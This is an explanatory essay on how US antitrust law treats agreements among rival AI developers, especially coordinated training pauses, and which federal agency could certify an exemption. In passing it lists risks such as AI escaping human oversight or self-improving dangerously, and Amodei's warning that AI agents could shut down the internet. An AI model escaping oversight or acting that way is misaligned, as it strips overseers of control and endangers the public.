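# Which Federal Agency Should Certify Antitrust Exemptions for AI Safety Agreements

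## Why AI safety agreements raise an antitrust problem and what a certifier would decide

Antitrust law stops competing companies from acting together at their customers' expense. The central US statute is the Sherman Act of 1890, and Section 1 makes many agreements between competitors illegal. In recent years researchers, and lately the heads of several leading AI companies, have proposed that rival developers agree on measures to make AI safer. To an antitrust lawyer, some of those proposals look much like the agreements Congress wrote Section 1 to stop.

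A safety agreement is an agreement between competing AI companies meant to reduce a danger from AI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists the forms it could take. Companies could test each other's models, tell each other about accidents and near-misses, exchange methods for keeping models under control, pool computing power for safety work, or write common technical standards. These mostly leave each company free to build and sell what it likes. The list also includes the coordinated pause, which limits that freedom because several companies stop or delay training or releasing models on shared conditions.

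Congress could remove the legal risk by passing an antitrust exemption, a statute under which specified conduct does not count as an antitrust violation. It would then have to choose whether to let companies rely on the statute directly or to require certification, in which an agency (the certifier) formally finds that an agreement meets the exemption's conditions before the companies act on it. Which agency suits the job depends on what it would have to decide, and that depends on the law the exemption would set aside.

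### Section 1 and the coordinated pause

Section 1 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, it would outlaw most commerce, since any contract restricts what its parties can do. Courts have therefore read it to ban only unreasonable restraints, and they use two main tests to identify them.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff first shows harm in some market, usually with evidence that the companies have enough power there to raise prices or lower quality. The companies can respond by showing a benefit to competition, such as a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff may still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have delivered the same benefit. These cases take years and a good deal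 of expert testimony.

Under the per se rule, courts treat a short list of agreements between competitors as illegal without weighing any justification for them, and the plaintiff has to prove little more than that the agreement existed. Price fixing is the best-known example. Agreements to limit output are also on the list because they have a similar effect. When rivals agree to make less, buyers pay more or get less for their money.

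In a coordinated pause, rival companies promise each other to hold back new models, which closely resembles an agreement to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) concludes that a court that saw the pause as an output restriction would hold it illegal per se. A company that pauses alone avoids this risk because Section 1 covers only agreements, but its pause achieves little if rivals carry on. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, conceded in a June 2026 essay that a unilateral pause would only change which company leads. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank focused on threats to human survival, asked all labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter. No lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

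The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies structure it. The most developed scheme is one that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Evaluators test frontier models (the most capable ones) for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate the capability and find ways to contain it, and work resumes once the model meets defined safety thresholds.

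Felstead sorts the versions of this scheme by how firmly they bind the companies. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, under only public pressure, there is no agreement and little to worry about. Labs that sign a pact with each other risk per se treatment, because the pact is a "naked" restraint, one that serves no joint product or venture. In an intermediate version, each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend but still risky, because one company's failed test takes another company's product off the market, and antitrust lawyers have long dealt with hub-and-spoke conspiracies, in which rivals coordinate through a common partner without signing anything among themselves. To hold, a pause needs commitments, duties to notify, verification and some penalty for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those features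 to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

Per se treatment is likely but not certain. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court case that Felstead quotes on output limits, a college sports association had restricted how many football games its members could televise. The Court said that such limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because a sports league cannot exist unless its members agree on some things. It still struck the restriction down. AI companies could try a similar argument, that nobody can offer safe frontier models while everyone races. The argument is harder for them than for a league, because they can sell their products without agreeing on anything.

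### Why a safety defense may fail

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) suggests that even under the rule of reason, a judge would not consider the companies' argument that the pause protects the public from a catastrophe.

The Society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding by forbidding members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the Society argued that the rule protected the public, because price competition would push engineers into cheap, hasty work and make buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Without finding that the engineers were wrong about the danger, it held that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A court applying the rule of reason therefore asks how an agreement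 affects competition and cannot consider the argument that competition itself is dangerous.

A coordinated pause rests on that argument. Its supporters believe that the race between labs makes AI dangerous and that slowing the race is the remedy.

Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI differs in kind because the possible harms are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. On that view, a court might go easier on a monitored pause that only a test result can trigger. The point about outsiders seems weak, since a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired the engineer, as the Society argued. The size of the harm may still distinguish AI, but the 1978 opinion sets no level of danger above which the defense becomes available. Companies probably do better when they can present safety as a quality that buyers want, because courts accept that companies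 compete on quality. That approach works for a shared testing standard but poorly for an agreement whose immediate effect is that buyers get no new model.

### Who can sue

Four kinds of plaintiff can enforce the federal antitrust laws. The Justice Department brings civil cases and, for per se offenses, criminal cases that can send individuals to prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brings civil cases. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private parties can sue for three times their losses, plus lawyers' fees.

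Much of the antitrust risk comes from private suits. Suppose, using modest figures, that a jury finds a pause cost each of ten million subscribers two dollars a month in lost quality for a year. The loss would be $240 million, and the award would be triple that, or $720 million. Each defendant is liable for the whole sum, and a company that pays more than its share cannot recover the excess from the others.

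An agency's promise not to sue does not stop these plaintiffs from suing. The Justice Department already issues business review letters, which tell companies whether it intends to challenge conduct they propose. A favorable letter gives no immunity. It does not bind the FTC, a state attorney general or a class of subscribers, and the Department itself can change its position if the conduct turns out differently in practice. Felstead writes that a company's general counsel has to weigh the prospect of years of litigation, with triple damages, follow-on class actions and state officials whom federal enforcement policy does not restrain. That prospect can deter an agreement that might well have survived in court. Only Congress can remove the risk of suits from all of these plaintiffs.

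### The slowdown call of 2026 and the lawsuit it drew

Until summer 2026, this was discussed mostly in law reviews and policy submissions. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many signers wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

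Amodei went further on September 12 in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes a three-part plan. Labs would give outside evaluators access like an employee's. Frontier companies would coordinate with each other, with help from the United States and other democratic governments. Those governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) turned the essay's title into a question about whether the industry should police itself.

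In the middle part of the plan, Amodei wrote that the government need not take part in the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" under antitrust law. That waiver would cover companies that compare test results or discuss a common standard. The plan is broader, because Amodei also hoped that the labs would agree on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Such a limit would restrict output, even if the waiver covered the talks that led to it. The bill that Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July is also narrower than the plan and would exempt only the sharing of threat information, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026).

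OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the day the essay was published that the industry should "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also endorsed the idea. Altman disagreed with Amodei about the law, writing that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian lab Cohere, objected to the request itself, saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for such a consequential technology. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. President Trump, whose administration has favored light regulation of AI, opposed the slowdown as a whole.

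Within a week, on September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California (*Buist v. Anthropic PBC*). They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. They claim they were harmed because slower progress makes a paid subscription worth less, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They seek triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

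*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) examines the complaint, which contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. They also cite the waiver request, arguing that the companies showed they understood the conduct as coordination when they asked for permission, and showed intent when they went ahead without it. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety fears are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they do not need to, because a sincere fear would be no defense.

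Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal judges dismiss complaints that show rivals behaving alike without facts that point to an agreement. The suit is vulnerable on this point because executives who praise the same essay may have agreed only on a sentiment. The plaintiffs' stronger evidence is a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Press reports from September 2026 cover the filing but mention no ruling. Even if a judge dismisses the case, company lawyers will have noticed that the complaint came six days after the essay.

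### Guidance, notice, certification and mandate

Companies that want legal assurance for a safety agreement could get it in several ways, which differ mainly in whom they bind. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than talk of a waiver suggests, and that existing avenues offer different degrees of protection and oversight. That is plausible for testing and information sharing, but the existing avenues are not enough for a pause.

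Guidance is the lightest form. The agencies publish a general account of how they read the law, and companies draw their own conclusions. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration among competitors from 2000 until they withdrew them in 2024, and in 2026 they opened a public inquiry into the subject. Felstead wants new guidelines to spell out when a court or agency should judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason. That would help a little, but guidance is only the two agencies' view, and neither a judge nor a private plaintiff has to agree with it. A business review letter is more specific because it covers one plan by one set of companies, but it has the same limit.

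Under a notice system, companies tell an agency about an agreement but don't have to wait for its approval. The protection they get in return depends on the statute. Congress used this system in 1984 for joint research ventures. If partners file a notice with the Justice Department and the FTC, and someone later sues and wins, they owe only actual damages instead of triple damages. Notice is quick, which matters if companies need to respond to a dangerous capability right away, but it also means that nobody in government has judged the agreement before it takes effect.

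With certification, that judgment comes first. The companies submit their agreement, and the certifier tests it against the conditions in the exemption. If it meets them, the certificate protects the conduct it describes. Congress could bar all suits over certified conduct or only suits for damages. Conduct outside the certificate would remain open to suit. If the certificate covers a halt in training and the companies also agree to hold back a finished product, the second agreement is not protected. Certification can protect far more than guidance does, but it causes delay and gives the certifier a great deal of power.

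A legal mandate works differently from all of these, because it leaves nothing for the companies to agree on. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a specified capability threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Anthropic has asked for something close to it. On the day of Amodei's essay, the company's policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would require testing of frontier models, with power to block unsafe ones. A mandate needs a regulator but no certifier, so the choice of certifier matters only while Congress prefers to let companies make their own arrangements.

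Congress could also write an exemption with no certifier at all. If it wants one, the candidates are these:

- The Justice Department, whose Antitrust Division brings the government's civil and criminal antitrust cases.
- The FTC, which enforces antitrust law in civil cases alongside it.
- The Commerce Department, which has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an AI testing and standards body housed in the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
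- A new AI regulator, which Congress would have to create. Amodei argued in June 2026 for AI regulation modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration.
- A national security body, which could examine classified evidence about what a model can do and what foreign rivals are building.

### A running example and five questions

For example, a certifier might review an agreement among three companies to halt all training above a set amount of compute (the total calculation used to make a model) whenever an outside evaluator finds a dangerous capability named in the agreement in any of their models. The companies could resume once their safeguards pass the evaluator's tests.

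Suppose the named capability is guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon, and the evaluator finds it in the first company's newest model. The first company halts. The second also halts, though it was two weeks from finishing a large model that has shown no sign of the capability. The third delays a large run it had planned to start in the spring. Customers of all three keep using older models. The agreement is working as intended, but a plaintiff's lawyer could accurately describe the same events as three rivals withholding better products from the market.

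Before it certified this agreement, an agency would need answers to five questions.

1. Is the danger real? The trigger is a test result, and a test can mislead. A model might pass an exam on biology and still be useless to someone at a laboratory bench, or it might tell people only what a good library would. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Huamani and Chan that companies must keep investing in "scientifically valid" ways to measure their models, and some critics of Amodei's plan doubted how independent outside evaluators would be. The certifier would have to judge the test and the tester, and decide whether the capability deserves a place in the agreement at all. *Professional Engineers* keeps a court from weighing any of this as a defense.

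2. Does the halt reduce it? The model that failed the test already exists, and stopping the next training run does nothing about that one. The halt helps if the next models would be worse, or if the companies spend the time on safeguards that they would otherwise have skipped. It helps less if developers outside the agreement are close behind. Anthropic itself has warned that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". So the certifier would need a view on companies that never applied to it, some of them abroad.

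3. Is the halt no broader than needed? In the example the second company stops although its own model has shown no fault. Perhaps that is right, because similar models tend to acquire similar abilities. Perhaps it would be enough to hold back release while training continued, or to halt only runs that resemble the one that failed. The compute threshold matters here, and so does the test for resuming: if the evaluator can keep moving the bar, a halt of weeks becomes one of years. A judge would recognize this inquiry from the last step of the rule of reason. The difference is that the certifier has to weigh alternatives for their effect on safety, and there may be no track record for any of them.

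4. What does it do to competition? A halt freezes the order of the race. If the first company leads the market and the second was about to overtake it, the agreement protects the leader, and it does so even if nobody planned it that way. Critics saw that risk in September: the investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making the case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. There is also a quieter effect. To run the agreement, the companies must tell each other, or a common evaluator, when they train and on what scale, and rivals who know each other's schedules find it easier to stop competing on price as well. The certifier would have to measure these costs and say what size of risk reduction justifies them.

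5. Are the companies keeping to it? They could break the agreement by training in secret, which defeats its purpose. They could also overdo it, by stretching the halt to products that the certificate never mentioned or by staying halted after the safeguards have passed, because a rest from competition is profitable. No one can settle this on the day the certificate issues. It takes people with access to the companies' computers for as long as the agreement lasts, something like the evaluators in Amodei's plan, with their offices, badges and company laptops. It also takes an agency able to withdraw the certificate when those people report a breach.

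## The case for having no certifier

Congress would need no certifier if it passed no exemption. Many of the people who responded to Amodei's request in autumn 2026 would prefer no exemption, for different reasons. Some believe the companies want protection from competition. Others, including many antitrust specialists, think current law already leaves room for honest safety work, provided the agencies explain how they read it. A third group thinks the government should order the safety measure directly, so that the companies have nothing to agree on.

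### Protection for the leading companies

On September 15, the week after Amodei called for a slowdown, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said at Georgetown University that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks they want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Ferguson called this his personal opinion, named no company, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy.

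He objects to combining an antitrust exemption with safety regulation. Suppose three large labs agree to slow down. In an open market, a fourth company can keep going, release a better model and take their customers. But if a law requires every frontier developer to pass expensive tests before a release, the three labs can afford them and the fourth perhaps cannot. The regulation then keeps out the rival that would have made the slowdown costly, while the exemption removes the risk of a lawsuit.

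In October the Trump administration called the AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. (A moat is investors' term for whatever keeps rivals away from a profitable business.) By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Amodei's essay had asked only for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations, and the broader request probably added to the suspicion.

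David Sacks, who was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has distrusted Anthropic's motives since at least 2025. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks had accused the company of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". In August 2026 he said that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

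Sacks answered the September essay by telling the companies to slow down but ask for nothing in return. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his demand that they stop pretending the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also told them to stop seeking an approval process that would displace product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for the harm a defective product causes. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence "is for you to agree not to ...".

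An antitrust lawyer would tell both companies to ignore this advice, taken literally. Two competitors that agree not to build a product have restricted output, and without an exemption they have no protection when someone sues. Sacks may have meant that each lab should decide alone. That is lawful, and it does happen. In August 2026, OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training that followed a hack involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But a company loses little ground by spending two weeks on security, whereas it could lose the lead by halting for six months. Sacks has no answer to the race to the bottom on safety, which the philosopher Amanda Askell and her co-authors, quoted in Lawfare, called a "collective action problem", in which every developer would gain from cooperation but each expects to do better by defecting.

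His alternative, liability, works best when a company can pay for the damage and the victims can trace it to a product. Neither condition is likely to hold if someone uses a model to help build a biological weapon and thousands of people die. Liability may still make companies more careful about ordinary defects. Congress could keep it in full while exempting a safety agreement from antitrust law.

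Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, write from the other side of politics, in the liberal magazine *Washington Monthly*. They do not oppose safety talks and offer a way to structure them "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Readers who share their low opinion of the current government would presumably take little comfort from a certificate from one of its agencies.

The concern about incumbents is well founded for a coordinated pause but much weaker for sharing threat information. A lab gains no market share by warning its rivals about a new way to steal model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). The concern is also weaker when an exemption has a certifier, since the certifier's job includes weighing the harm to competition. Critics answer that the companies would capture the certifier as well.

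### Existing law with better guidance

For more than two decades, companies considering working with a competitor could consult the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which the FTC and the Justice Department issued in April 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies chose between the per se rule and the rule of reason, and worked through hypothetical cases. They also set out two "safety zones" in which the agencies would ordinarily not challenge a collaboration. One covered companies that together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. The other covered joint research that competed with at least three independent research efforts.

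The agencies withdrew the document in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. They said it no longer reflected case law or the way companies do business, and told companies to consult the statutes and court decisions instead. The FTC voted three to two to withdraw it, with Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, voting against.

The agencies' 2026 inquiry is about whether to write new guidance, and the phrase "potential additional guidance" in its title shows that they have not committed to doing so. Abbott's *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* is one of the comments, filed for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November 2026, which suggests that the agencies had not yet replaced the old document.

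Officials have so far spoken only in general terms. In April Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" but did not want companies "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reported that another senior US official said enforcers would need to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. A company lawyer could not approve an agreement based on either statement.

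The best evidence of what antitrust specialists think is *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published on November 17. The Chamber asked contributors how the law should treat competing AI firms that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. They could answer either that no exemption is needed or that "an exemption or guidance" is.

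Of the seven replies that the Chamber quotes, two reject an exemption without asking for guidance. One of these says "There is a long history in U.S. antitrust disfavoring antitrust exemptions" and recommends that the government regulate AI directly. The other suggests that a standard-setting organization could address safety concerns under current law. Four respondents want guidance but no exemption, and the shortest of their replies says only "No exemption is needed but guidance would be welcome and useful." Only one respondent would accept either guidance or an exemption, fearing a "slippery slope" if companies coordinate without one or the other.

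The contributors' reasons are more useful than these numbers, which are weak evidence of what the profession as a whole thinks. The Chamber chose the contributors, though it says they come from across the political spectrum, and it published neither their names nor their number. Its second answer option also combined guidance with an exemption, so a respondent who wanted only one had to explain.

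One respondent warned of a long history of industries that set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) supports this warning. Makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential fire-safety code, and said that plastic gave off toxic fumes when it burned. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code, and the recruits helped vote down plastic pipe by 394 to 390. The Supreme Court refused to treat the campaign as protected lobbying and upheld the steel makers' liability to a maker of plastic pipe. So a standard-setting body, which one of the Chamber's respondents proposed as a solution, can become a means of excluding a rival. The case also shows that existing law can catch this kind of abuse, which favors leaving the law as it is.

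The respondents disagree about whether the rule of reason can handle AI safety. One thinks that it "can handle the current need for legitimate cooperation". Another objects that agencies and courts would have to offset harm to competition with benefits of a different kind, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and which is beyond the agencies' "remit and expertise". The second respondent seems to be right about a pause. If the law excludes a safety defense, the agencies would have to tell the companies so in any honest guidance. Even the 2000 guidelines would not have helped, because their safety zones did not cover agreements that are illegal per se, and three of the leading labs would almost certainly exceed the zones' limit of 20 percent combined market share. New guidelines could resolve much of the uncertainty about joint testing or accident reports, however, because those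 agreements already have a fair chance under the rule of reason.

Even well-written agency guidance leaves private plaintiffs and the states free to sue. So does a business review letter, which can also take months to arrive. One respondent who recommended such letters asked for "prompt (!)" replies. If an evaluator finds a dangerous capability, the companies in the running example need to know that week whether they may all halt.

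Agencies can also withdraw their guidance, as they did in 2024. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to bring an antitrust suit for damages. If companies signed an agreement in 2027 relying on new guidelines, and the next administration withdrew those guidelines in 2029, private plaintiffs could still sue over everything the companies had done since signing.

### An order from Congress

Felstead considers a mandate the cleanest solution. The Chamber's respondent who wanted "a system of ex ante regulation of AI", meaning rules that apply before any harm occurs, was asking for something close to it. The legal basis is *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), in which landlords in Berkeley, California, argued that the city's rent ceiling was a form of price fixing. The Supreme Court disagreed because the city had imposed the ceiling on its own authority, and landlords who obeyed it had not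 agreed on anything. AI companies that obeyed a federal order to stop training would likewise not be conspiring.

The companies could campaign for such a statute together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law, including one that would hurt their rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly ask Congress for a compulsory pause at little antitrust risk, although a private agreement to pause could bring them a lawsuit.

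Encouragement from officials is no substitute for an order. In the 1930s a group of oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known of and approved the program. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. White House support alone could not protect a pause today either. The lawyers in the September suit evidently had this in mind. According to Stan, they state in their complaint that no waiver exists, that Congress has enacted no exemption, and that no agency has compelled the conduct.

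In practice, a mandate would also apply to labs that would never sign a voluntary agreement, and the leading companies would not get to choose its terms. The main difficulty is that no such statute exists and the President opposes a slowdown. Congress has struggled to pass even much narrower measures. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill earlier in 2026. By September 18, no exemption had become law.

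A mandate would also require most of a certifier's work. Someone would have to define the dangerous capability, choose the tests, decide when training may resume, and check that the companies had stopped. If Congress wrote all of this into the statute, the thresholds could be out of date within a year. If it left the details to a regulator, it would have to choose an agency and give it the technical staff that a certifier would need. The regulator would not have to formally decide whether the safety gain justifies the loss of competition, because Congress would have already decided that.

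People who accept Ferguson's argument cannot easily support compulsory testing, since it is the kind of regulation he calls a barrier to entry. Opponents of an exemption agree that Congress should refuse it, but some want less government control over AI than there is now and others want far more.

### Why immunity is hard to withdraw

An opponent of exemptions can admit that guidance is weak and a mandate unlikely, and still want Congress to wait. Congress can later loosen a law that turns out to be too strict, but excessive immunity would be harder to withdraw, because the companies that benefit will lobby to keep it and need only prevent a vote on repeal.

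Older antitrust exemptions have lasted for decades. Congress gave insurers a broad exemption in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 and withdrew it from health insurers only in January 2021. Other insurers still have it. The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, which exempts associations of exporters, also remains in force. One of the Chamber's respondents feared that short-term politics would shape an AI exemption and that technology would soon make its rules obsolete while they remained law. The attempt to add such an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, does not ease that fear.

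Waiting is also risky if the danger is close. Amodei said in September that AI agents could gain the ability to shut down the internet in as little as six months. If he is even roughly right, a Congress that waits for clear proof would act too late for a pause to help.

Congress can also limit how long an exemption lasts. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about hacking threats without antitrust liability, and no agency certifies the exchanges. That works because Congress could describe the permitted conduct precisely in advance, and the same approach would suit a law on sharing AI threat information. Congress set the act to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and companies went about six weeks without its protection until a spending bill revived it. An expiry date can therefore end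 an exemption for reasons unrelated to its merits.

A pause is harder to describe in advance, because its proper length and scope depend on what the tests find. Certificates could handle this better than a standing exemption. If each one expired after six months, a bad agreement would lose its protection unless the agency renewed it, and Congress would not have to vote. The companies would have to justify the agreement again twice a year with new test results, whereas insurers have kept most of their exemption since 1945 without having to justify it on a schedule.

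## The case for the Justice Department

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division is the natural first choice to certify exemptions. It brings the government's cases against cartels and is the only agency that can bring criminal ones. For decades it has also told companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The main AI antitrust bill of 2026 also gives the Department the central role, although the bill requires only notice, not approval.

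### Experience with cartels

A certifier has to tell a sincere safety agreement from a cartel that uses safety as a cover, and the Division has dealt with many cartels that had cover stories. In the 1990s the world's main producers of lysine, an amino acid that farmers add to animal feed, fixed its price. They used a trade association as a pretext for their meetings and prepared false agendas. An executive at one of the producers, Archer Daniels Midland, secretly recorded the real conversations for the FBI. The company pleaded guilty in 1996 and paid $100 million in fines for this cartel and another in citric acid.

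That experience would help a certifier judge how an agreement affects competition and whether the companies are keeping to it. In the running example, the companies have to share their training schedules. A cartel lawyer would want to know who receives those schedules at each company, whether the same people set subscription prices, and what else comes up on the calls. The Division routinely asks companies such questions in merger and joint venture cases.

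Its criminal powers also matter. An individual convicted under Section 1 faces up to ten years in prison. Under its leniency policy, the Division does not bring criminal charges against the first company that reports a cartel and cooperates, and a 2004 statute lets that company limit what it owes private plaintiffs to actual damages. If the three companies halted training as agreed and then began fixing prices, only the first to report it could escape prosecution, and all three would know this from the start. Leniency works best among companies that have little trust in each other, such as rival AI labs. It would do less to expose a company that trained in secret, because cheating on a halt is not an antitrust crime.

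### How a business review works

Under a Justice Department regulation from 1968, companies can ask the Division to review conduct before they begin it. They write to the Assistant Attorney General and describe what they propose to do. The Division does not review conduct that has already begun, and it may decline any request.

The companies must then disclose all relevant information, including background information, copies of the documents that would put the plan into effect, and detailed descriptions of any related oral understandings. The Division can ask for more and makes its own inquiries, for instance with customers and competitors. The Assistant Attorney General or a delegate then signs a letter stating whether the Division currently intends to challenge the plan, though the Division can also decline to take a position. Companies cannot rely on anything an official tells them orally.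 The Division publishes the request with its letter and later releases the supporting documents, except those the companies show good reason to keep confidential.

A favorable letter does not bind the Division, but according to the regulation, the Division has never brought a criminal case over conduct it had cleared after full disclosure. That record would reassure an executive deciding whether to sign a pause agreement.

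The reviews "often take months", according to the Just Security article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Members of the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors of the 2026 bill, wrote the article and have an interest in showing that existing tools are too slow. But the Division's own targets support their claim. Since 1992 it has aimed to answer certain requests about joint ventures and information exchanges within 60 to 90 days of receiving all the documents.

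The Justice Department's Antitrust Division can work faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the Division and the FTC promised to answer requests about COVID-19 and public health within seven days of receiving the necessary information. In early April the Division cleared a plan by McKesson, Cardinal Health and three other distributors to work together to get protective equipment to hospitals. But those companies were helping federal agencies that had asked for help, and AI companies that wanted to halt training against the President's wishes could not count on the same speed.

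A letter from October 2000 covers the plan that comes closest to an AI safety agreement. The Electric Power Research Institute, which power companies fund, wanted those companies to share good practices for protecting their systems from hackers and physical attack, and to tell each other about weaknesses. The institute promised to keep prices, purchasing and future products out of the discussions. With those limits, the Division saw no threat to competition and said it did not intend to challenge the plan.

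An AI company that wants to warn its rivals about a method of stealing models could copy the power companies' arrangement almost line by line. That arrangement would not help with a coordinated pause, because the power companies never proposed to generate less electricity. The Division can hardly write that it does not intend to challenge an agreement it believes is illegal per se. To clear a pause, the Division would need a new legal standard from Congress as well as more staff.

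### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* as S. 5105. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, the same day, and the House referred it to its Judiciary Committee.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. According to a summary from Senator Schiff's office, Chinese labs used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to harvest more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. American labs have been slow to coordinate a response. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He testified that antitrust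 concerns had kept the labs from even discussing how to counter distillation, Just Security reports.

The bill protects coordinated pauses as well as the sharing of threat information. Mills described it as an exemption for sharing threat information, which is understandable given the emphasis on sharing.

The exemption covers only six kinds of risk. One is the theft, distillation or development of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that seriously threatens national security. The others are substantial help with biological, chemical, nuclear or similar weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human oversight, AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these, and unauthorized access to AI. The biological capability in the running example clearly qualifies.

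Companies may exchange information or assistance about a covered risk if they do so in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with it. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff. The companies do not have to notify anyone, but each recipient must have internal controls that limit other uses of what it receives. This part of the exemption does not permit price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts, monopolization or the exchange of price and cost information.

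**Joint delays.** Companies may also "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI, solely to reduce covered risks. Before the delay begins, they must send the Assistant Attorney General a written notice that identifies the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not have to wait for an answer, so the three companies in the example could send their notice the morning after the failed test and halt the same day.

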